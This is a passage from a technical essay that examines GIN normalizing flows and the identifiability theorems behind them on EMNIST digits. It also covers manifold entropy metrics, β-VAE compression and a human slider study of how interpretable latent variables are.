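Here μ(*u*) and σ(*u*) are the mean and standard deviation of the variable among images with the same label, which the program computes from the current batch. The first term averages about one half whatever the network does, so training mostly lowers the sum of ln σ. It has to do this by making the variables within each digit more nearly independent and normal, because the network keeps volume constant and so cannot shrink them all towards zero.

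In the example with 1s and 7s, slant and thickness have standard deviations of 2 and 1 among the 7s, so their product is 2. The mixed variables each have a standard deviation of 1.58, so their product is 2.5. Separating slant and thickness lowers the total by ln(2.5/2), or 0.22, for every 7, so training favors it. Training did not favor separation in Ardizzone and colleagues' MNIST model, because its latent variables had the same distribution for every digit. Sorrenson and colleagues say this is why its variables were rotated.

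Another reason they kept volume constant was to rank the variables by importance. PCA ranks its components by their standard deviations, which works because it only rotates the data. They expected a volume-preserving network to keep this link between a variable's spread and its importance.

But constant volume is a much weaker requirement than preserving lengths, as a rotation does. A network could double one variable and halve another, and the decoder could undo both changes. The volume, the images and the training objective would stay the same, but the ranking of the variables by standard deviation could change. The ranking therefore depends partly on which of these solutions training reaches, and whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

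### Artificial data with known factors

Sorrenson and colleagues first tested GIN on data whose factors they knew. They drew points with two informative factors from five clusters, each with its own label, mean and variances. The theorem requires five clusters for two factors (2 × 2 + 1 = 5). They added eight noise variables that were about a hundred times smaller, then passed all ten variables through a RealNVP network with random weights to mix them thoroughly.

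With 100,000 points, GIN gave a large standard deviation to two of its ten variables, which matched the true factors, and a small one to the other eight. The ranking by standard deviation was correct in this case, though constant volume does not guarantee it.

With 10,000 points, one factor was recovered well, but the other split in two. One learned variable captured it mainly for two of the clusters, and another captured it for the rest, so the ranking showed three important variables instead of two. Sorrenson and colleagues trace the split to gaps between the clusters. Where no data points lie between two clusters, the model cannot match a variation in one to the same variation in the other, so it can use a separate variable for each. More data helped by filling the gaps, as long as they were not too wide. Starting with too low a learning rate also split true variables.

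They repeated the test with only three clusters, fewer than the theorem requires, and got essentially the same results. They conclude that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for recovering the factors.

This is decent evidence that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable because the clusters really were normally distributed and the network that tangled the data was closely related to GIN.

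### The EMNIST run

For EMNIST, Sorrenson and colleagues trained GIN on all 240,000 training images with their ten digit labels. They used batches of 240, so each batch held about 24 images of each digit. They passed through the data 95 times, with a lower learning rate for the last 50 passes, and added a little random noise to the pixels on every pass. Without noise, a corner pixel that is blank in every image would have a standard deviation of 0, and ln σ would fall without limit.

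They then sorted the 784 variables by standard deviation. The curve drops steeply, then bends sharply, and the many variables after the bend have little spread. They compared it with the curve from PCA, which has no such bend. That comparison uses MNIST for PCA and EMNIST for GIN, so the dataset differs as well as the method, though I doubt this accounts for much of the difference.

The cutoff after variable 22 came mainly from looking at traversals. Changing any of the first 22 variables visibly changes the digits, but these changes stop abruptly at variable 23. Later work found that the number of variables found depends on how one measures a variable's effect.

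Sorrenson and colleagues call the first eight variables global, because they affect all digits more or less equally:

| Variable | What it changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | width of the top half |
| 2 | slant or angle |
| 3 | height |
| 4 | bend through the centre |
| 5 | line thickness |
| 6 | slant of the vertical bar in 4, 7 and 9 |
| 7 | height of the horizontal bar |
| 8 | width of the bottom half |

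The first eight variables are the ones with the largest standard deviations, and most of them, but not all, are global. Variable 6, according to its name, affects only three digits, and variable 7 raises a horizontal bar, which a 0 does not have.

The other 14 are local, meaning that each changes only one region of some digits. Five of them affect particular strokes. Variable 13 turns the stroke at the top left of 2, 3 and 7, variable 16 changes only the lower-right stroke of a 2, variable 17 the top-left stroke of a 4, variable 18 the top stroke of 5 and 7, and variable 20 the curvature of the vertical stroke of a 4. Three others change how open the lower loop is (10), the shape of its top part (14) and the thickness of the upper loop (21). The remaining six shift or reshape whatever part of the digit is in a certain place, such as the middle right (11) or the top right corner (12).

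The model can learn variables like these because the spread of each variable can differ between digits. For example, variable 16 can encode the shape of a stroke among the 2s and only noise among the 7s.

InfoGAN and JointVAE found slant, width and thickness on MNIST but no local variables and no height. Sorrenson and colleagues suggest that height may have been too subtle for those methods, or may not be discoverable in MNIST, which is smaller than EMNIST. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because GIN differed from the earlier models in its architecture, use of labels, number of variables and training data.

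### One width or two

GIN also learned separate variables for the width of the upper and lower halves, where earlier models had a single width variable. Sorrenson and colleagues say this makes sense because the two halves can vary independently.

The digit labels could plausibly have produced this split into upper and lower width. Overall width and top-heaviness, which are the sum and difference of those two widths, would describe the same digits just as well. But the bottom of a 9 is often a single stroke, so its width varies little, while the width of the loop varies a lot. The reverse is true of a 6. Suppose that the upper and lower widths are independent among the 9s, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Their sum and difference then have a correlation of (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25) = 0.88, so they are not independent within each digit, as required, whereas the upper and lower widths meet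 the requirement.

The theorem uses this kind of information, which a model without labels would not have. However, both width variables also change the slant somewhat, as Sorrenson and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem rules out such mixing if slant and width are among the true factors.

The mixing of slant and width may have arisen because the assumptions fail, because training stopped short of the best solution, or because the true factors differ from what people mean by slant and width. It may also be partly an illusion, since widening the top of a 7 to the left moves ink in much the same way as leaning the digit backwards. Castro and colleagues' program could settle how much the slant really changes, because it measures width along the direction of the slant.

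### Ten labels for 22 variables

The theorem requires *nk* + 1 labels, which for 22 normal factors is 22 × 2 + 1 = 45. EMNIST has ten digits, which is enough labels for four factors (which require nine) but not five (which require eleven).

Sorrenson and colleagues acknowledge that four latent variables is "almost certainly too low a number" for handwriting and that they are working outside the guarantees of the theory. They point out that the artificial test also succeeded with too few labels, and they argue that the EMNIST variables are interpretable and detailed enough to suggest that the assumptions hold approximately.

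A later theorem by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) seemed to close the gap. Their paper, *Nonlinear ICA Using Volume-Preserving Transformations*, makes the same count for MNIST and then assumes that the true decoder also preserves volume. Under that assumption, they claim that two labels are enough for any number of factors, provided that each factor has the same mean under both labels and that the ratio of its two standard deviations differs from that of every other factor. They argue that a volume-preserving model can only be wrong by a rotation, apart from reordering the variables and changing each one separately, and that the second label rules out the rotation.

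This cannot be right for three or more factors. Suppose that three factors all have mean 0, with variances of 1, 1 and 1 among the 1s and 1, 1/2 and 1/3 among the 7s. The density of the 1s then depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂² + *z*₃², and that of the 7s only on *z*₁² + 2*z*₂² + 3*z*₃². Now let every point move, so that

- *z*₁ changes at the rate *z*₂*z*₃,
- *z*₂ changes at the rate −2*z*₁*z*₃,
- *z*₃ changes at the rate *z*₁*z*₂.

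Both sums stay constant during the motion. The motion also preserves volume, because each variable's rate of change does not depend on that variable. If we stop the motion at any moment, the new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, for the 1s and for the 7s, but each new variable mixes all three factors. The example meets every condition that Yang and colleagues set.

With one label, points could circulate along the contour lines of a single hill. With two labels, they have to stay on the contours of two hills at once, but in three dimensions they can still move along a curve. Some freedom to move remains whenever there are more factors than labels. Ten labels therefore cannot determine 22 normal factors, even with unlimited images and a volume-preserving decoder, unless something else restricts the decoder.

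The count also explains why the result of the artificial test does not carry over to EMNIST. The test had two factors and three labels, so no such motion was possible. The theorem's conditions were stricter than necessary in that case, but the EMNIST model falls short of them by much more than the test did.

None of this shows that GIN's variables are wrong. Strange curved mixtures fit the data, but a network may rarely learn them. Yang and colleagues report that their model recovered the factors of artificial data well from two classes and that more classes did not help. They also found interpretable features on MNIST with two classes. So training may favour unmixed variables because of something about the network. The evidence for GIN's 22 variables would then be the same kind as for a VAE's variables, with some extra help from the labels.

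### Are there really 22?

The artificial data give a second reason for caution. The factor that split in two did so because the clusters were too far apart. Digits of different classes are also far apart, since few people write something halfway between a 1 and an 8. Yang and colleagues note that classes in real datasets usually have gaps between them. EMNIST has 24,000 training images for each digit, compared with about 2,000 per cluster in the failed test, but its images vary in many more than two ways.

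Some of GIN's local variables look like the result of splitting one factor into several variables. Variable 2 controls slant in general, and variable 6 controls the slant of the vertical bar in 4, 7 and 9. Variable 12 changes the top right corner, and variable 19 extends the digit towards the top right. If one property of the hand's movement appeared as different variables for different digits, the true number of factors would be below 22.

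Other local variables are harder to explain this way. The lower-right stroke of a 2, for example, has no obvious counterpart in other digits, and people plausibly vary it separately.

The number could also be too low, because the label 7 covers sevens with and without a crossbar. About 5% of the sevens in EMNIST have one, or roughly 1,200 training images, but Sorrenson and colleagues saw none in the sevens that GIN generated. GIN uses one bell curve per variable for all sevens, which is a poor way to describe a feature that is either present or absent. When its discrete variable had extra values, JointVAE tended to put sevens with and without a crossbar in separate groups.

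GIN is invertible, so it must encode the crossbar of a real seven somewhere. To draw cleaner samples, Sorrenson and colleagues varied only the first 22 variables and held the others at their means, and they say that this preserves the full variability of digit shapes. It cannot do so if one in twenty real sevens has a crossbar and none of the sampled sevens do. Either the crossbar depends partly on variables that they counted as noise, or it requires combinations of the first 22 that random sampling almost never produces.

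### The label as the writer's decision

The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent once we know the label. Sorrenson and colleagues justify this by treating the label as a stand-in for the writer's decision. If that decision causes the hidden variables that guide the hand, those variables can be independent once the decision is made. The researchers take the model's success as a sign that the assumptions are approximately true.

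I find the causal story reasonable but incomplete, because the hidden variables depend on the writer as well as on the decision to write a 7. If people who slant their sevens strongly also tend to write them narrow, slant and width are correlated among the sevens, and conditioning on the label doesn't remove the correlation. A model that has to produce independent variables would then have to mix slant and width to some degree, which might be why GIN's width variables also change the slant.

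The argument that GIN's success supports the theorem's assumptions is even weaker. The evidence for that success is that people could name what they saw in the traversals. But stroke thickness is easy to name even though it combines several causes, so good names are little evidence that the assumptions hold.

There is some evidence, beyond the variables' names, that at least the larger variables have a common meaning across digits. Sorrenson and colleagues drew one set of latent values, expressed as standard deviations from the mean, and generated all ten digits from it. The digits had a consistent style. The model could instead have used a variable for one purpose among the 3s and another among the 8s, as the split factor in the artificial test shows.

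### More conditions

Sorrenson and colleagues propose two ways to bring the method closer to the theorem. One is to split the labels further, for example into sevens with and without crossbars. That would probably help with the missing crossbars, but eleven labels would cover only five factors. Reaching 45 labels would require dividing every digit into four or five kinds, and someone would have to decide what those kinds are.

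The other is to replace each label with the probabilities that a classifier gives to the ten digits. One image might be 90% a 7 and 10% a 1, and another 60% a 7 and 40% a 1, so there would be far more than ten conditions. I think this is flawed because the probabilities come from the image, which is an effect of the factors. A short top bar makes a 7 look more like a 1, and so does a steep stem. Among sevens that the classifier rates 60% likely to be a 7, those with a longer bar would therefore tend to have a steeper stem. Fixing the probabilities creates a correlation between factors that may have been independent before, and the theorem needs them to be independent.

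The writer's identity might be a better conditioning variable. The NIST forms came from 3,600 writers, which would supply far more than 45 conditions. Writers cause the shape of the digits instead of resulting from it, and two people surely differ in how much their slant varies from one 7 to the next. The pen would no longer count as noise, since it differs between writers. But each writer contributed only about a hundred digits, which is not much for estimating the mean and spread of 22 variables, and the gaps between writers might cause the same splitting as the gaps between digits.

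All these proposals need information besides the images, and GIN used a label for each of its 240,000 digits. Its result therefore does not contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which is about learning from images alone. Sorrenson and colleagues restrict their claim to labelled data and say it is unclear whether the method extends to data with few or no labels. Digits are easy to label, but in much scientific data nobody knows the classes in advance, and Sorrenson and colleagues call finding a suitable condition an important open problem.

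If the digit labels determine the variables, a second model trained from a different random start should find the same ones, apart from order, shift and scale. Sorrenson and colleagues describe a single EMNIST model, but their public code, vislearn's *GIN*, includes the EMNIST script, so anyone could train ten models and correlate their variables without new information. Agreement would not prove that the models had recovered the variables writers use, because models with the same architecture can share a bias toward the same wrong answer. But if variable 16 changed the stroke of a 2 in one model and had no counterpart in the next, it would be hard to maintain that writers use it.

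## Testing the count of 22: the 2025 re-analysis of EMNIST models

For *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, 2025), Daniel Galperin and Ullrich Köthe, one of GIN's three inventors, trained a second GIN model on EMNIST that differs from the first. They also trained other normalizing flows and several β-VAEs on the same kind of digits. They wanted to find out which latent variables matter, and how much their effects overlap, without a list of true factors. By their measure, the importance of GIN's variables declines gradually, with no cutoff at 22.

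### How a small standard deviation can hide a large effect

Sorrenson and colleagues ranked GIN's 784 variables by standard deviation and expected constant volume to make this ranking meaningful. But a decoder can keep volume constant and still reverse the order. For example, it could multiply changes in variable A by 4 and changes in variable B by ¼, which leaves volume the same because the two factors multiply to 1.

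We can measure the size of a change in an image by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If 25 pixels each gain 0.4 units of ink, the size of the change is √(25 × 0.16) = 2.

| | Variable A | Variable B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the latent variable | 0.5 | 4 |
| Factor by which the decoder stretches it | 4 | ¼ |
| Standard deviation of its effect on the image | 2 | 1 |

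B varies eight times as much as A inside the model, but A changes the image twice as much.

Training does not correct this, because the sum of logarithms that GIN minimises is the same either way. Here the sum is ln 0.5 + ln 4 = 0.69, and for a network that stretched neither variable it would be ln 2 + ln 1 = 0.69.

With 784 variables, constant volume barely limits how much a decoder can stretch any one of them. It could stretch one by a factor of 100 and compensate by shrinking each of the other 783 by 0.6%. If the stretched variable had a standard deviation of 0.02, its effect on the image would be 2, as large as A's, but it would rank far down among the variables that look like noise.

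### Manifold entropy

Galperin and Köthe instead measure a variable's importance by its effect on the image. If we let one latent variable vary as it does in the model and fix the others, the decoded images trace a curve through the space of all possible images. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional version of these. Manifold entropy is the entropy of the images along the curve, and it is higher when the images are more spread out.

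It depends on the decoder's Jacobian *J*, which has one column of pixel changes for each latent variable. The length of column *i*, written ‖*J*ᵢ‖, is the factor by which the decoder stretches variable *i* at a given point. The manifold entropy of that variable is

*H*ᵢ = entropy of the latent variable + average of ln ‖*J*ᵢ‖

For a normal variable with standard deviation σ and a constant stretch, the manifold entropy is 1.42 + ln(σ‖*J*ᵢ‖). This gives 1.42 + ln 2 = 2.11 for variable A and 1.42 + ln 1 = 1.42 for B. The latent entropies, which ignore the decoder, are 0.73 for A and 2.81 for B.

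Only the differences between these values are meaningful. A variable with an image effect of 0.01 has a manifold entropy of −3.19, which is possible because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. Storing the pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would add 5.54 to every value, but the gap between A and B would still be ln 2, since A's effect is twice as large on either scale.

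In PCA, the simple case, each image is the average image plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and the weights are the latent variables. Each pattern has length 1, so every column of the Jacobian does too, and a variable with standard deviation σ has manifold entropy 1.42 + ln σ. Manifold entropy therefore ranks the variables in the same order as standard deviation. If we gave every weight a standard deviation of 1 and rescaled the patterns to compensate, the standard deviations would no longer distinguish the variables, but the manifold entropies would not change. So a variable's importance, measured by manifold entropy, does not depend on the scale the network uses for it.

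Averaging the logarithm of the stretch can understate the effect of GIN's local variables, which mainly change certain digits. Suppose a variable has an image effect of 2 on images of the digit 2 and 0.02 on the other nine digits. Its logarithmic average corresponds to an effect of only 0.03. A variable that changed every digit by 0.05 would rank above it, although hardly anyone would notice a change that small. GIN's variable for the lower-right stroke of a 2 is of this kind, so a variable with low manifold entropy can still have a visible effect.

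### Overlap between variables

A ranking says nothing about whether two variables do the same thing. For that, Galperin and Köthe use manifold total correlation, which is the sum of the manifold entropies of the single variables minus the entropy of all of them together. They took their inspiration from the principle of independent mechanisms, the idea that the separate parts of a process that produces data do not carry information about one another. In the metric, this becomes a matter of geometry. If the latent variables are independent, the total correlation is

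average of (sum of ln ‖*J*ᵢ‖ − ½ ln det(*J*ᵀ*J*))

and it is zero when all the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular. In GIN, the determinant term is zero for all 784 variables together, because the network preserves volume, so the total correlation is just the sum of the average logarithms of the stretches.

For two variables whose columns meet at an angle θ, the formula reduces to −ln sin θ, which is 0 at 90°, 0.14 at 60°, 0.69 at 30° and 1.75 at 10°. Galperin and Köthe call this pairwise quantity the mutual information of the two variables' effects. It shows which pairs of variables overlap, whereas the total correlation is a single number for the whole model.

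A very small 1 illustrates the calculation. It is an upright bar whose outline has eight pixels, three down each side and one at each tip.

- Thickening the stroke adds one unit of ink to all eight pixels.
- Making the digit taller adds one unit to the two tips.
- Leaning it forward adds one unit at the upper right and lower left, and removes one at the upper left and lower right.

Multiplying the changes for thickness and lean pixel by pixel gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. These add up to 0, so the two effects are perpendicular and their mutual information is 0. The products for thickness and height add up to 2. Their columns have lengths √8 and √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 2/4, the angle is 60° and the mutual information is 0.14. Lean is also perpendicular to height, so the total correlation of all three effects is 0.14 as well.

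### Decoder-based and encoder-based measures

The mutual information gap and most similar scores use the encoder and need images with known factors. The manifold metrics also work on EMNIST because they use the decoder and need only the model itself.

A variable can appear to represent different things depending on whether we look at the encoder or the decoder. In the eight-pixel 1, the decoder's thickness variable adds ink to both the sides and the tips. An encoder for the same model works out thickness from the sides alone, because the ink at the tips also depends on height. It works out height by subtracting the ink at the sides from the ink at the tips. A map of the pixels the encoder uses for thickness would therefore leave out the tips, which would mislead someone about to move the thickness slider. The decoder's map correctly shows that the tips will change too. The two maps agree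 when the columns are perpendicular.

Encoder-based scores also pick up correlations between the variables, which is why Castro and colleagues needed partial correlations. Changing one variable in the decoder while holding the rest fixed avoids the problem. The automated traversal that Lang and colleagues published in 2026 also works from the latent variable to the image. Summing their table's entries for one variable over all the pixels gives roughly the square of σ‖*J*ᵢ‖, the same image effect that enters manifold entropy.

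A decoder-based measure is also limited, because it describes the images that the model produces, which may not be good digits. A model that could only draw 3s might have a very low total correlation, so the metrics mean little without a separate check that the generated digits resemble real ones.

### A second GIN on EMNIST

The repeated GIN has 5,214,400 adjustable parameters, about twice the original's 2,620,192, and was trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 95.

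When Galperin and Köthe sorted the variables by standard deviation, the curve again flattened near 20. The bend appeared with a different network, which is decent evidence that it was not an accident of one training run. But some variables with negligible variance still changed the images. When Galperin and Köthe plotted manifold entropy instead, the values fell gradually.

These findings weaken the argument for 22, which relied on the bend in the curve and on the traversals. The bend alone leaves the exact cutoff open. In the traversals, Sorrenson and colleagues captioned the rows for variables 23 and 24 "no effect". Each row moved its variable by two standard deviations either way, so any large effect on the image would have been visible even if the variable's standard deviation were tiny.

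Both observations can therefore be correct, each for its own network. The first GIN may have had no visible variables beyond the 22nd, while the second, with more parameters and about ten times as many passes, learned to use some of the variables in the flat part of the curve. In that case, since both networks learned from EMNIST digits, the abrupt stop was a property of the first trained network and not of handwriting.

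When the variables' effects decline gradually, the number counted as important depends on a threshold. For example, suppose the strongest variable has an image effect of 2 and each further variable has 10% less than the one before. The 22nd then has an effect of 0.22 and the 23rd has 0.20, which is the same 10% drop as between any other two neighbouring variables. A threshold of 0.21 gives a count of 22, while lowering it to 0.1 gives 29.

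But neither curve measures how many variables have distributions that differ between digits, which is the number GIN's recovery theorem is about. We could look for these variables by encoding the training images and comparing each variable's mean and standard deviation across the ten labels. With 24,000 images per digit, even a difference between two means of 3% of a standard deviation would be distinguishable from chance.

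Such a test might not give a clear number either. Most variables in an imperfectly trained network would probably differ slightly between digits, so a researcher would again have to decide how large a difference counts.

### Choosing where the bend falls

Galperin and Köthe also trained flows with a reconstruction loss, an extra term in the objective that rewards the network for rebuilding each digit from a chosen number of its latent variables. The bend then appeared at the number they had chosen, whether 10, 20 or 100. Training with this term was unstable, and they hand-picked the runs they present. These runs are good evidence that a flow can learn such a division, but not that it usually will.

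The results make it hard to read the number of factors off a curve, because EMNIST digits can produce a sharp bend at 10 in one model and at 100 in another. With only ten variables available, the network presumably has to combine variations that could have had separate variables in the larger set. Both models may still represent the images accurately, since each can encode the finer detail in its remaining variables.

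Sorrenson and colleagues did not choose 22 in advance, so their result is not circular in this way. But their objective and architecture also influence where the bend falls, though less obviously than a reconstruction loss does. A bend is best treated as describing how a particular training method distributes variation among its variables. Being able to choose the number helps a designer who wants ten useful sliders, but it is less useful for learning how many things a writer varies.

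### How much the architecture matters

Galperin and Köthe also compared types of flow. One model was based on GLOW, which Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in 2018. GLOW stores several numbers, called channels, for each position in the image and mixes them using learned weights between its coupling layers. Another model was a wavelet flow, which separates an image into coarse shapes and increasingly fine details.

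The manifold total correlation was about 1.9 for the GLOW-like flow and about 0.5 for the wavelet flow. The paper gives no unit, so the individual values are hard to interpret, but their ratio is nearly four to one whether they are in nats or bits. This difference fits the paper's broader conclusion that some architectures are more likely than others to learn variables with separate effects.

The wavelet flow's advantage probably comes partly from its built-in arithmetic. The simplest wavelet transform replaces each block of four pixels with their average and three differences. If the upper pixels are 0.8 and 0.6 and the lower ones are 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5. The left-minus-right difference is (0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.1, the top-minus-bottom difference is (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2, and the diagonal difference is 0. The flow then treats the averages as a smaller image and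 repeats the transform.

Increasing any one of these four numbers adds or removes ink in a fixed pattern, and the four patterns are perpendicular to one another. A network that starts from them has little overlap before training, though its learned layers can add some. However, there is no everyday word for "the left half of this block is darker than the right half", so an architecture can reduce overlap without making its variables easier to name.

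### β-VAEs with larger and larger β

Galperin and Köthe found that increasing β, the weight of the KL penalty, made their β-VAEs more compressed, with the variation in the images concentrated in fewer variables, but not more disentangled. Above a β of about 20, the models failed.

The objective itself suggests why β might compress a model without disentangling it. Suppose that the reconstruction score is the usual one for normally distributed pixel noise with a fixed variance *s*²:

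−‖*x* − *g*(*w*)‖²/(2*s*²) − β × KL

Dividing everything by β doesn't change which model is best, and it gives

−‖*x* − *g*(*w*)‖²/(2β*s*²) − KL

This is the objective of an ordinary VAE whose pixels have noise variance β*s*². Raising β therefore has the same effect as assuming noisier images. The model stops encoding faint variations first, because it now treats them as noise.

With a linear decoder, we can calculate exactly which variables remain. If the images vary along some direction with variance λ, the best model uses a latent variable for that direction only if λ is greater than β*s*², and the variable's image effect is then √(λ − β*s*²). Take three directions with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and let *s*² be 0.5:

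| β | Effect of variable 1 | Effect of variable 2 | Effect of variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As β increases, the variables drop out one by one until the model encodes nothing. The numbers in this example are invented, and they determine where the collapse happens. The directions of the surviving variables do not depend on β. A linear VAE already has perpendicular decoder columns when β is 1, because its encoder gives each variable its own standard deviation, and a larger β only shortens those columns.

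Decoders for digits are not linear, so a larger β could still change how the variables divide up the variation, but it evidently didn't help on the EMNIST digits. Higgins and colleagues reported near-perfect scores for β-VAEs on simple generated shapes, though their score measured agreement with known factors rather than overlap in pixels. The EMNIST result agrees better with Pastrana's unlabelled model on MNIST, in which one variable still turned an 8 into other digits at β = 10.

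### Low overlap can favour the wrong variables

The manifold metrics are computed without the true factors, so they cannot show that a model has found them. If two variables have equally large and perpendicular effects on the image, rotating the pair leaves the effects perpendicular. A model that puts slant and thickness in separate variables and one that mixes them can therefore both have a total correlation of zero.

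A mixed model can even score better. Return to the eight-pixel 1, and suppose that writers vary thickness and height independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model that recovers both exactly has a total correlation of 0.14, because both variables change the tips. Now define two mixed variables:

- *w*₁ = 0.96 × thickness + 0.29 × height
- *w*₂ = 0.96 × height − 0.29 × thickness

This is a rotation by about 17°, so the mixed variables fit the images equally well if thickness and height are normally distributed. Raising *w*₁ by one unit adds 0.96 units of ink to each side pixel and 1.25 to each tip. Raising *w*₂ by one unit removes 0.29 from each side pixel and adds 0.67 to each tip. Multiplying the two effects at each pixel and summing gives about −1.67 over the six side pixels and +1.67 over the two tips, so the effects are perpendicular and the total correlation is zero.

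The mixed model gets the better score, although its second variable makes a digit taller and thinner at once. PCA would choose the same two variables. A low total correlation means that the variables have separate effects on the pixels, but the writer may not have controlled those effects separately.

Measuring changes in pixels also differs from the way people see handwriting. Adding a six-pixel crossbar to a 7 is a change of size √6 = 2.4. Thickening the same 7 slightly, by 0.35 units at 60 pixels along its edges, is a change of size 2.7. Moving the 20-pixel stem of a 1 sideways by one pixel empties 20 pixels and fills 20 others, a change of size √40 = 6.3. A reader would spot the crossbar at once and might miss the other two changes, but the crossbar is the smallest of the three when measured in pixels.

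## Whether people understand the variables: the interactive reconstruction study

Measures computed from pixels cannot show whether a latent variable means anything to people. Ross and colleagues tested this in 2021 with their slider task. They expected people to learn what each variable does through practice, if it has a clear meaning.

### Matching a target with sliders

The participant changes one generated image to match another, the target, using one control for each latent variable. A continuous variable has a slider, which usually covers the range of values the variable takes on test images. A discrete variable has a row of unlabelled buttons. The image changes as the participant uses the controls, and a percentage shows how closely it matches the target. The question ends when the percentage reaches a threshold. Participants may give up on a question after actively trying for 30 seconds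 (45 on MNIST).

Suppose the target is 2 units thicker than the starting digit and otherwise the same. If the model has separate variables for slant (*s*) and thickness (*t*), one move of the thickness slider is enough. If it has the mixed variables (*s* + *t*)/√2 and (*s* − *t*)/√2, the participant must raise the first by 1.41 and lower the second by the same amount. After the first move, the digit is one unit thicker but also leans one unit further, which looks like a mistake, and some people would undo it. Both models can draw the target exactly, so the extra effort comes only from the choice of variables.

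Ross and colleagues recorded every movement and computed five measures:

- **Completion rate:** the share of questions that the participant solved.
- **Response time:** the average time spent on a question.
- **Slider distance:** the total movement of the sliders, in full slider widths, with each press of a button counting as 1.
- **Error over time:** the squared pixel difference between the two images, added up over the whole attempt.
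- **Difficulty:** a rating from 1 to 7, given after finishing with a model.

Adding up the error over time separates people who head straight for the target from people who wander. If the error is 100 for 10 seconds and 20 for the next 30, the total is 1,600. If it stays at 100 throughout, the total is 4,000, although both attempts lasted 40 seconds.

The design draws on research into how people learn. Participants see the whole, unsimplified model. They see its variables acting together because explaining interacting parts one by one can make them harder to understand. The explanation is part of the task, whereas in many earlier tests of interpretability it appeared elsewhere on the screen, and participants could ignore it and guess.

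### A check on models with known variables

A new test needs models whose ranking is already known. Ross and colleagues used dSprites and a dataset of their own, Sinelines, in which each example is a curve of 64 points:

*x*ₜ = *z*₁*t* + *z*₂ + *z*₃ sin(*z*₄*t* + *z*₅)

The five factors in Sinelines are the slope and height of a straight line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave. Its "true model" is the formula that combines them. For dSprites, the true model is a decoder trained with that dataset's own five true factors as input. The study compared the true model with a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, each with five latent variables, assuming that the true model is the easiest to understand and the autoencoder the hardest.

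The researchers recruited 15 people for each dataset on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone worked with all three models in random order and answered five questions on each.

| | dSprites: solved | Difficulty | MIG | Sinelines: solved | Difficulty | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 75% | 4.2 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| VAE | 51% | 6.2 | 0.09 | 63% | 4.1 | 0.15 |
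| Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 0.03 |

The 15 people rated the autoencoder's difficulty on dSprites at 6.93 on average, so 14 of them must have given it the maximum of 7. On both datasets, completion differed significantly between the true model and the autoencoder, even under the threshold that Ross and colleagues set to allow for their 435 statistical tests (*p* below 0.00011).

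The mutual information gap (MIG) ranks the three models in the same order, but its values poorly reflect the size of the differences. The dSprites VAE scores 0.09, much closer to the autoencoder's 0.03 than to 1, yet people solved more than three times as many questions with it as with the autoencoder. Partly separated variables seem to help people more than the MIG suggests.

Three graduate students described their thinking aloud, and their comments may explain why people rated the VAE about as easy as the true model on Sinelines but nearly as hard as the autoencoder on dSprites. On dSprites, one student worked out all five sliders of the true model during the first question, but found that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally and had to experiment. On Sinelines, the VAE had separated slope and height from the wave, and another student found those two sliders quickly.

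People failed a quarter of the dSprites questions even with the true model. Knowing what five sliders do doesn't guarantee a 90% match in the time available, so a completion rate is only informative when compared with the rate for another model on the same data.

### Guessing one variable's value

Ross and colleagues also ran a more conventional quiz. Participants saw an image and decided whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. Some could consult traversals, shown as five rows of seven images, each row from a different starting point. Others could consult eight example images for each of the three levels. All participants answered two questions on each variable and learned the right answer after each question.

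The quiz did not distinguish between the models. On dSprites with examples, people answered 75% of the questions correctly for the true model, 76% for the VAE and 61% for the autoencoder. With traversals, they answered 60%, 73% and 56% correctly. On Sinelines with examples, the autoencoder came first with 81%, against 67% for the VAE and 65% for the true model. People also rated the autoencoder the easiest of the three on Sinelines, with either kind of help. None of these differences met the strict threshold, but a working test should not rank the autoencoder above the true model, which is the formula that produced the data.

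The autoencoder probably did well because examples with high values of a variable looked much alike, and so did examples with low values. Participants could match an image to the group it resembled without knowing what the variable did. One of the students called this "blind trust" in visual matching.

The true model did badly because some of its variables are hard to read from a single image, even for someone who understands them. A wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near 2π. If the amplitude is close to zero, changing the frequency has no visible effect. If the frequency is very low, the wave looks like a straight line, and a change in amplitude looks like a change in slope. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem as phase.

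The layout mattered too. In the dSprites traversals, people answered almost every question on vertical position correctly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images. Printing the images in a row can therefore make a variable hard to understand even when its meaning is simple.

These results are strong evidence against this kind of quiz, but weaker evidence against traversals. Ross and colleagues designed the quiz to break their own principles. It showed one variable at a time, kept the explanation apart from the question and gave feedback only after each answer, any of which could have caused the failure. The traversals also did not do clearly worse than the examples. Someone who looks along a row of digits may well form a correct idea of a variable that this kind of quiz would not reveal.

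### Models of MNIST

MNIST has no true model, so Ross and colleagues tested five methods that researchers expected to differ: an autoencoder, a VAE, InfoGAN, and two versions of the β-TCVAE, which is a VAE with an added penalty for statistical dependence between the latent variables. In the second version, the decoder also received the digit label during training, so users could choose the digit with a button.

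Recruitment continued until each of the seven conditions had 15 people, 105 in all. Each person worked with one model and answered seven questions. The variable counts in the table exclude the labelled model's digit buttons.

| Model | Variables | Solved | Difficulty | Error over time (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
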